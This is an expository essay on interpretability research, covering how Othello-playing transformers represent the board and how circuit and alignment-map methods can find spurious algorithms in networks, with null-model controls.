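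Another reply is to widen the definition of induction to include concept heads, and perhaps function-vector heads, as more advanced forms. Some of these heads do seem to develop from ordinary induction heads. But *From Copying to Composition* (2026) lists several other mechanisms that researchers now credit with using context, including a head that suppresses copying. If "induction" covers most of these, saying that induction explains in-context learning means little more than that attention heads find and use relevant earlier text. That is true of almost any working transformer, and we can know it without examining the model's internals.

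## Othello-playing networks and the state of the board

A network can continue repeated text by finding an earlier token and copying what came after it. Predicting moves in a board game is harder because the legal moves depend on the board position, which a list of moves doesn't show. In 2022, researchers reported that a transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves kept track of the board. They presented this as evidence that such networks can learn a world model, an internal representation of the process that produces their training data.

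### How a person would program the game

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs along a row, column or diagonal, between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

In the games researchers used, black starts on D4 and E5, and white on D5 and E4. Black can open at C5, for example, because the white disc on D5 then lies between black discs on C5 and E5 and turns black.

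A person would program this by storing the contents of all 64 squares. To list the legal moves, the program looks outward from each empty square $s$ in each of the eight directions $d$. The move is legal if, for some direction and some $k\geq 1$,

$$s+d,\ \ldots,\ s+kd\ \text{ hold the opponent's discs and }\ s+(k+1)d\ \text{ holds the player's own}$$

The same check shows which discs to flip. The program then updates the board and starts the next turn from the new position.

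A network could match this program in a weaker or a stronger sense. It might only represent the board internally and use that representation to choose moves, or it might also update the board and find the legal moves by general rules that work the same way on every square. Researchers have much better evidence for the weaker claim.

### Reading the board from the activations

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to C5. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games.

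On games outside the training data, the first network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorisation, the team also trained a network on 20 million games that never opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That network's error rate was 0.02%.

Making legal moves is weaker evidence that a network represents the board than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

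Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations, while their nonlinear probe had a layer of ReLU neurons and could do some computation itself. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
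| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe made about 15 times as many errors on the random network as on the trained one, so the trained network must have done most of the computation needed to get from the moves to the board. Because the list of moves completely determines the board, the probe might have computed the flips itself, but then it should have done fairly well on the random network too, since some information about the moves survives there.

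The interventions are better evidence that the network uses the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a disc of the opposite colour on one square. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the altered board with the network's top $N$ predictions, and counted the wrong and missing moves. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment.

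In another test, on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the right moves for these positions.

The edits had to cover five successive layers because later layers partly restored the original disc. Li and colleagues also used gradient descent to find each edit, which gave them enough freedom that an edit could have changed more than the one disc.

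### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded from the poor results of linear probes that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, re-examined the network trained on random games and reached a different conclusion. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than by colour. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for colours.

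The two labellings contain the same information once we know whose turn it is, but the choice between them matters a lot because colour is an exclusive-or of whose turn it is and whether the disc is "mine" or "yours". A disc is black if it is black's turn and the disc is "mine", or if it is white's turn and the disc is "yours". A weighted sum of the two facts cannot compute an exclusive-or, but a probe with a hidden layer can.

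The linear probes' error rates fit this explanation. On average, about 47% of the squares are occupied. A probe that could tell which squares were occupied but had to guess the colours would get about half of those wrong, or 23–24% of all squares. The linear colour probes in both studies had error rates close to that.

A linear representation also allows a much simpler intervention. To change a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream at each layer:

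$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the probe's direction for the new label on that square. Flipping a disc this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the gradient method's 0.12. Removing discs from the board reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the probes and also reports near-perfect edits. These edits make the objection that a flexible search produced the results much weaker.

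### Prediction or search

The new labels came after linear probes had failed on the old ones, so this was not a successful prediction. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this, describing "mine" and "yours" as sensible in hindsight and treating the result as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". A probe's success is weaker evidence if researchers can keep changing the labels until it works.

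The researchers had little room to tune the new labels in this case, because whose turn it is determines the label for every square at every move. The labels also follow from the rules of the game. The program's test for a legal move refers to the player's own discs and the opponent's, not to black and white. Trying two sets of labels instead of one can at most double the chance of a false positive, and a 99.6% success rate on held-out games was already unlikely to be due to chance.

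The relabelling also led to findings that the probe results did not guarantee. Besides the edits, Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer network and got almost the same result, with 99.5% accuracy for the new labels and about 75% for colours. They cite an earlier blog post by Nanda, so they knew what to look for.

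This was a search, but a very short one with good follow-up tests. It is also a useful case for anyone worried about confirmation bias, because most people would describe an Othello board by colour, and the linear probes did not support that description.

### A board that is readable but unused

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. Even one with a single layer and a single attention head chose a legal move about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the board from its activations about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, where the probe was about 91% accurate. But when the researchers edited the board encoded in the one-layer network's activations, its moves did not change to match. A four-layer network with one head per layer responded to such edits much as the eight-layer network did.

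This is probably the clearest example in the Othello studies of why a successful probe is not enough to show that a network uses the board. We might expect this result from the architecture, because the probe reads the output of the network's only layer and no later layer could turn a board into a list of legal moves. The readable board is therefore likely a by-product of whatever else the layer computes.

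The eight-layer network showed a similar pattern. Edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, even though the probes there were among the most accurate, apparently because the network had already used the board state by then.

A network could also keep a second copy of the board that the probes miss. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, checked for this by erasing the directions that their probes used and training new linear probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is no better than guessing among three labels. This rules out a second linear copy at the layer they tested, but not a copy in some other form.

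The program described earlier needs the state of the board before it can list any moves. To check whether the network works in the same order, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which it had all 64 squares right and the earliest at which it had all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the network often got the moves right at an earlier layer than the board. This was still true when the researchers counted only the squares needed to make each move legal.

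Late in the game, most of the board is full and each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may be able to use shortcuts. But editing its internal board state still worked in the second half of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The internal board state therefore seems to be one of several things that affect the network's moves throughout the game.

Other kinds of network seem to learn something similar. For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned very similar features, which the researchers matched between models with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. This supports the universality hypothesis, but it is only indirect evidence that the models represent the state of the board, because networks trained on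 the same games could also agree if they all represented which squares are currently legal.

### Why the network cannot update the board step by step

The stronger version of the match fails in one respect because the transformer has too few layers to update the board move by move. The program gets each new board by changing the previous one, so after 60 moves it has made 60 updates in a row. A transformer with eight layers has only eight sequential steps for each prediction. If it finishes the board for move 20 in its fifth layer, the first few layers can't use that board when they process move 21.

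The network has to compute the current board from the whole list of moves in a few parallel steps, so it cannot carry out the full sequence of move-by-move updates. Nanda and colleagues were therefore surprised to find that it also represents which discs the latest move flipped, which would be an obvious thing to track when updating the board one move at a time.

Working out which squares are empty is easy, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Attention heads in the first layer pass along information about which moves have appeared, and a probe can then tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Working out who owns each disc is much harder, because a disc can change color many times.

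### One neuron, two positions

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) studied how the network computes the state of the board. Their best guess was that it combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, though they could not rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm.

Their main example is a second-layer neuron that follows this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". "Theirs" (the same as "yours" above) refers to the player who just moved, because the network is now predicting the other player's move. A first-layer neuron helps check the conditions by blocking the second-layer neuron when nobody has played on B4.

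Suppose white has just played A4, so the network is predicting black's move. The table shows two positions in which black already had discs on B4 and C4.

| | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| D4 and E4 before the move | White on D4 | Black on both, with F4 empty |
| Discs that A4 traps | B4 and C4 | Only B5, on the diagonal to a white disc on C6 |
| Correct label for B4, C4 and D4 | "Theirs" | "Mine" |
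| Label the neuron favours | "Theirs" | "Theirs" |

In the first position, the neuron gives the right result. In the second, its conditions are still met, but white's move flipped nothing along that line, so the neuron pushes all three squares towards the wrong label. Other neurons then have to correct the error. Lin and colleagues found that when this rule misfires, the network takes more layers to reach the correct labels. They also saw the labels of many squares strengthen and weaken repeatedly through the early layers, as we would expect if the network were adding up rules that are usually but not always right.

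This neuron's rule also applies only to those squares, whereas the program would use the same code to handle the same pattern one row over.

### Neurons that detect legal moves

The later layers are more orderly. A move is legal when the board has a particular pattern, such as two of the opponent's discs to the right of the square followed by one of the player's own. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that detect one or more such patterns for a single square almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which counts both false alarms and misses) above 0.99. Neurons of this kind in three of the layers together detected 75.2% of all the patterns. With a looser cutoff and a wider choice of neurons, this rose to 90.6%.

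These percentages may be slightly too low, because the 1,036 patterns Lin and colleagues count include 76 for the four centre squares, where nobody can play. Excluding them leaves 960 patterns and raises the 75.2% to about 81%.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. They used decision trees, which predict a number from the answers to a short series of yes-or-no questions. Each tree could use up to four questions in a row about the owner of a square, the latest move and which discs that move had flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 (counting from 0), or about 45%, a tree explained more than 70% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The rest may follow longer rules or do something that no short rule describes.

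In one test, the team replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still chose legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons, or fixing them at their average activation, sharply reduced its accuracy. The trees therefore capture most of what those neurons contribute to choosing legal moves.

In a second, more specific test, the researchers chose two patterns for each square that could make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern, and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where the other pattern did. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 area, where the method worked best.

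| Effect on the move's probability | Pattern whose neurons were off | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly have some of the specific effects the trees describe. The paper's abstract emphasises a five- to tenfold difference, but the average drop in probability was only twice as large. In about two-thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network must also predict these moves in other ways.

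*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) tests rules for flips based on a direction and the number of discs to flip before reaching one of the other player's. Singh and colleagues say that Maar also identified circuits that carry changes in disc ownership from one move to the next, and that their own trees cannot describe these circuits.

### Whether many small rules can be an algorithm

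The title of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, by Lin and colleagues, suggests a contrast between a "bag of heuristics" and a real algorithm, as in the debate about arithmetic in language models. A reader commenting on the study questioned this contrast. In a fast parallel circuit for adding binary numbers, each component does a trivial operation on a few bits, and no single component looks like addition. Likewise, a compiled program that lists legal moves in Othello performs a long series of local checks. If a parallel machine did all those checks at once, they could easily look like a mass of unrelated rules.

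The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. If it could, the list may be a general algorithm that the network runs in parallel.

By that standard, the neurons that detect legal moves come fairly close to a match. The program's one-line condition generates all 960 patterns, and the network has accurate detectors for most of them. A transformer of this kind can't reuse one neuron for every square, so a separate detector for each square is about as close as it could get to the program's loop. The match would be stronger if the detectors for different squares shared a common structure, as the neurons in the permutation networks did.

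The rule for A4 does much worse on the same test. It does not depend on who owned the discs on B4, C4 and D4 before the move, so it is not a special case of the flipping rule. Lin and colleagues found no short description that would generate both such rules and the corrections they need. The network seems to get the right board by a method no person would write down.

All of this is consistent with the modest claim that the network represents the board and uses that representation. The network can assemble it from hundreds of unreliable rules, and it still counts as a representation of the board if it is nearly always right and the network's moves depend on it. But this also means that we can learn very little about how the network updates the board from probes and edits, even successful ones.

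### The same board by different routes

Players can often reach the same board by making moves in different orders. If a network relies on the board, its predictions should not depend on the order of the moves. Vafa and colleagues built their 2024 tests on this idea, which let them test a network without looking inside it.

In the first test, they took two different openings that led to the same board and sampled 30 continuations in which the network gave every move a probability above 1% after one of the openings. The network passed only if it also gave every move a probability above 1% after the other opening. In the second test, they took two different boards and looked for continuations that were legal on one but not the other. They measured what share of the real differences appeared in the network's predictions (recall) and what share of the differences in its predictions were real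 (precision). They applied both tests to the networks that Li and colleagues had trained.

| Network | Same board treated alike | Different boards: precision | Different boards: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games passed almost perfectly. This strongly supports the modest claim, because the evidence comes from the network's behaviour over whole continuations and does not depend on a probe.

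The championship network failed, even though a nonlinear probe could read more than 90% of the board's squares correctly from its activations. When the researchers also gave each chosen move a 10% chance of being replaced with another legal one, only 5% of this network's games stayed legal throughout, compared with 97% for the other network.

The comparison puts the championship network at a slight disadvantage. The test boards came from simulated random games, which look very different from expert play, and one improbable move among all the sampled continuations was enough to fail the first test. The championship network was also trained on far fewer games. But the two networks had the same architecture and rules to learn, so the difference must come from the training data. Learning Othello moves therefore doesn't by itself ensure that a network tracks the board consistently.

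### Learning a new task from the same board

A person who understands a position can easily answer new questions about it, such as who has more discs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests networks for this ability with an "inductive bias probe". An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow both. The method is to train the whole network a little further and see how it generalises, not to read its activations, as the word "probe" might suggest.

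They gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its predictions for other move sequences. They did this 100 times with different labels. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the prediction for sequence $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the resulting board, the first score is based on

$$P\left(\hat m_D(x_i)=\hat m_D(x_j)\ \middle|\ \phi(x_i)=\phi(x_j)\right)$$

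One score measures how often two move sequences that lead to the same board get the same answer, and a second measures how often different boards get different answers. The researchers rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

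Training on 20 million games gave the transformer no advantage in answering consistently for the same board or in distinguishing different boards. In four other kinds of network, the training improved consistency but made the networks worse at distinguishing boards.

The researchers suggest that the networks group together boards that have the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned one network to predict the full board, it often got some discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. They describe this as recovering "enough of" the board. This makes sense, since the networks' original training only rewarded getting the legal moves right.

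The team found a similar problem in physics. A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, but after fine-tuning to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law, so the task was possible.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the Othello networks understand the board as a person would, but they don't show that the networks have no representation of the board. One reason is that each whole board had a random label. A network that represents 64 separate squares will tend to give similar answers for boards that differ by only a disc or two, so it could score badly on the second measure even if it represented every square correctly.

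Another reason is that fine-tuning can draw on anything in the network, including the order of the moves, since the network needs information about earlier moves to work out the board. The score of 0.703 shows that the fine-tuned network did not rely on the board alone. But it could have represented the board accurately and still used other information that was easier to use for the new task. The Othello test was also narrow, as it used only 210 ten-move openings, all built around reaching one particular board.

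Vafa and colleagues could reply that a world model is useful only if a network draws on it for new problems. On their definition, a network that doesn't use its representation of the board when learning something new has not learned the world model. They have some evidence that this matters in practice, because networks with better scores also did better at learning three simple facts about the board, including which player had more discs. Li and colleagues asked only whether the representation controls the network's moves, and the later studies mostly support them on that.

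The two groups also studied different networks, so their results may not conflict. A direct check would be to fine-tune the original network on a new task and then edit its internal board with the vectors for "mine" and "yours". If the answers changed to match the edited board, the network would be using its board for more than predicting legal moves.

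## Finding algorithms in networks that contain none

The Othello probe that Li and colleagues trained did badly on a network with random weights, as it should. Some other methods fail this kind of check, and some find several incompatible algorithms in the same network.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, whereas most studies stop at the first good explanation.

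Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit as if it were a separate network, and 85 of the circuits computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then tried to read the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, which requires deciding which activations count as 0 and which as 1. There is often more than one possible threshold. For example, a neuron that adds the two input bits has an activation of 0, 1 or 2, so it is an OR gate if the threshold is 0.5 and an AND gate if it is 1.5. They accepted a reading only if the values of the earlier gates always determined the value of the next one. The perfect circuits still had an average of 535.8 acceptable readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

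They also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm. Within the depth they allowed, 56 formulas build exclusive-or from AND, OR and NOT. They picked two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values of each. Across the two algorithms, they found 159 ways to assign these values to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each.

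These totals somewhat overstate the problem, because two explanations count as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. Someone who wants to know whether the network computes an AND may not care which neurons compute it. The result for the two algorithms is more serious, because even a perfect score on swapping internal states did not show which one the network used.

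Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, which limits how well any test can distinguish between explanations. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. In a bigger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

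There is evidence of the same problem in language models, although nobody can list all their circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A large network has so many possible subsets of connections that some very different ones add up to nearly the same output. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

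It is less clear how much the alternative circuits differ in function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different structures carried out the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which would make the structural differences fairly harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varied seven choices that analysts must make and concluded that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

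### How a flexible map can match any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to whole neurons, but networks often spread a quantity over many neurons. Distributed alignment search allows for this by learning an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, some of which are supposed to hold the algorithm's intermediate value. To test this, researchers convert the activations from two inputs, swap those numbers, convert the result back and run the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the map so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

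The map is usually limited to a rotation or something close to it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, given a few other conditions.

Exclusive-or shows roughly why. Suppose a network computes it without ever computing the AND of its inputs, but we want to show that it does compute AND. Each of the four inputs produces a different pattern of activations, so a flexible enough map can convert each pattern into two labels, one for the AND of that input and one for the input itself. We then run the network on A=1, B=0 and swap in the AND label from A=1, B=1. The AND label is now 1 while the input label is still A=1, B=0, a combination that no real input produces. The map has to convert this combination back into some pattern of activations, and the network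 passes the test because we can choose a pattern that makes it output 0, as the algorithm based on OR and AND would.

This requires that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that every layer has, for each possible answer, some pattern of activations that produces that answer. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the first requirement, ignoring rounding. They also assume that one could list all the inputs (as with strings of text), that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, and that the network solves the task.

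The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting.

### A perfect score with random weights

They then tried to learn such maps in practice, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the next name accordingly. Sutter and colleagues looked for this algorithm in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using small invertible neural networks as the maps.

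They found it in untrained models of every size, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. This goes beyond the theorem, because a model with random weights can't do the task. The test sentences were not the ones used to train the maps, but accuracy was low in a separate experiment where the test sentences also used new names. The maps had probably learned a lot about particular names and little about how the model handles names in general.

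The results also offer some encouragement to people who use these methods, because the simpler maps could detect a change that training made in the model. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, but maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to trust linear maps here, but that they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they too may have been doing part of the task.

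### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. A scan involves many comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one in twenty comparisons on pure noise will look significant.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the name for any case where researchers run a full analysis on a system known to lack a mechanism and find the mechanism anyway. The paper collects examples from across the field, including probes, circuit discovery and alignment maps. It distinguishes four kinds of failure, all of which occur in the cases discussed so far or in the salmon study itself:

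| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, or on many uncorrected tests | The salmon |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | The simple account of induction heads, which recovered 35% of the loss |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | The two algorithms for exclusive-or |
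| Mismatch with the claim | The measurement is not about what the researcher claims | A board that a probe can read in a one-layer Othello network, which does not use it |

The paper's demonstration uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and analysed its activations in two ways. First, they took the main directions of variation in each layer and tested whether each correlated with how positive the review was. Some correlations were significant at the 0.05 level. This is the error that the salmon study demonstrated, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove it. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 100 tests, each needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less.

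They also trained a simple probe on each layer, and these probes predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. No correction of that kind removes this result, because the activations do contain the information. A network with random weights still gives every word its own vector, so its activations depend on which words are in the review. The probes' success therefore doesn't show that the network had computed the sentiment.

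To avoid this, the paper recommends comparing the trained network with null models instead of with random guessing. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on $B$ copies of the network with random weights and calculates

$$p=\frac{1+\text{the number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

Twenty copies are enough for $p$ to fall below 0.05, since $1/21\approx 0.048$.

The paper applies this control to three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The third probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names in a small Pythia model, whose random copies kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45%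 of the variance. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, while adding trained layers raised it slightly, and the gap between the two was clear by the last layers. The control measures what the trained layers add, so a layer that does no better than the random copies may still contain plenty of information about sentiment or grammar.

### Linear maps can also mislead

The most obvious reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. The proof does not work for these, and the restriction is reasonable because each layer starts by taking weighted sums, so a later layer can easily use any information that a weighted sum can recover. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that a rotation was enough to reveal the expected algorithm in a network trained to compare pairs of objects. They also know of no intermediate variable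 that a large pretrained language model represents non-linearly, though researchers have found some in small recurrent networks.

But linear maps are not completely safe. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Suppose one direction in its activations, $d$, records the subject's gender but has no effect on the verb, while a perpendicular direction, $s$, controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A linear map can pick out the direction halfway between them, $u=(d+s)/\sqrt{2}$.

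If the activations for "man" and "woman" differ by $2d$, swapping the part that lies along $u$ changes the activations for "man" by

$$(2d\cdot u)\,u=\sqrt{2}\,u=d+s$$

This moves them along $s$, although the two sentences did not differ in that direction. If the move is large enough, the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The map has only connected two unrelated directions, but the swap looks like evidence that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

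The team reports finding false features like this in pretrained models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. This is a serious problem for alignment search, because restricting it to linear maps was supposed to prevent such false findings.

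### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a network

Philosophers have had a version of this argument for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical states and program states is allowed, almost any object can count as running almost any program. Many philosophers responded by also requiring the object to have the right causes and effects, but the theorem suggests that this is not enough.

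Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still defend the permissive definition. If a map lets us control a network exactly as an algorithm predicts, they are willing to say the network implements the algorithm. But they argue that not every true claim of this kind is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new situations.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If we think the child judges each pair and then compares the judgements, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. A contrived map between the child's brain and that algorithm would give us no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which using linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables in a language model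 helped predict how well the model would do on variations of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

This seems right to me as a standard for explanation, but it concedes much of what the critics wanted.

A perfect score on swaps is no longer enough to show that an explanation is good, and the evidence has to come from inputs that weren't used to find the map. Testing on such inputs would catch failures like the one on new names in the experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues. Another part of the defence is weaker. Geiger and colleagues write that even multi-layered networks could not learn the contrived maps, but this seems true of only one of the algorithms tested, the one that copies the first input, where the score stayed at about 50%. Maps for the other algorithms were easy to learn.

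A less strict reply is that an explanation only has to help people predict and control a network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, so there will always be more than one interpretation, at different levels of detail. Judging explanations by their usefulness suits an engineer who wants to fix a model, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a network matches a particular algorithm, because several rival algorithms can pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view, but warns that tests of usefulness can produce false positives too if they have no null model.

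### Which earlier results are at risk

The theorem, the Pythia experiments and the parasite features all concern maps that gradient descent adjusts until the swaps give the predicted answers. The central results on Othello, induction heads and GPT-J's number helix do not depend on such maps.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained their Othello probes to read the board, then used the directions they found to change the network's moves as predicted. Because the probes weren't trained to find directions that steer the network, a parasite feature is a much less likely explanation. Probes in general are vulnerable to the random-BERT problem, but Li and colleagues' control deals with it in this case.

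Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly fitted a helix to GPT-J's activations before testing whether it changed the answers, and a helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect. Their claim that the model adds with the Clock is less secure, because several algorithms could turn two helices into a third. Some other work on arithmetic needs controls more. It would be useful to repeat the "carry potential" analysis and Nikankin and colleagues' labelling of heuristic neurons on models with random weights. Researchers using sparse autoencoders, which are similar to the tool Anthropic used on Claude, have found features that look interpretable even in random transformers. This weakens the case for the hand-written labels on Claude's features, but not for the experiments that changed those features and got the predicted answers.

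Induction heads are the least prone to false positives of this kind, since researchers can read the attention pattern directly without fitting anything. The difficulty with them is redundancy, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates with a system in which two parts, $A$ and $B$, both copy the input $X$, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only $A$ or only $B$ reproduces the behaviour perfectly. The two circuits are the same size, so choosing the smallest doesn't help. But if we set $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the output becomes 1, which the circuit with only $B$ fails to predict. Interventions can therefore separate explanations that ablation cannot, if researchers know which interventions to try.

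The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza was also about non-identifiability, since both formulas fitted the same logits fairly well. The compact proofs for permutation networks are better protected against wrong explanations than any of these results, because a wrong explanation produces a poor guarantee.

### Safeguards in practice

Comparing a network with random copies is easy, but passing the comparison is not enough to confirm an interpretation. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested labels for features that sparse autoencoders had found in two Pythia models. A feature earned a label if it was active before a particular token more than four times as often as the token's overall frequency would suggest. All 16 fake features failed this test. The researchers then removed the real features that had passed and checked whether the model got worse at predicting the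 labelled token specifically. It did for 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of matched controls, so more than half of the labels had no support from the second test.

Testing a rival explanation is often more informative than testing a random network, as it was for the Clock and the Pizza. Making predictions in advance, as Wu and colleagues did for permutation networks, also helps because it keeps researchers from adjusting an explanation to fit the results.

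The most direct way to test a method is to use it on a network whose algorithm is already known. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model to contain a particular circuit for sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. They can then score a method by how well it ranks the circuit's real connections above the others. This also shows when a method misses a mechanism, which testing on a network with random weights cannot show. But a circuit that people designed may be tidier and easier to find than one produced by ordinary training. For ordinary models, the benchmark has a private set of test sentences with names that are not in the public data, which should expose maps that have memorised names.

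No one seems to have systematically counted how often researchers use these safeguards. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that researchers typically report interchange intervention accuracy as a single number, with no estimate of its uncertainty. In the cases above, Li and colleagues used random weights, Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers, and Doshi and colleagues looked for waves in their multiplication network before training it. But Nguyen, studying the same kind of task two years later, compared the logarithm order with only one alternative.
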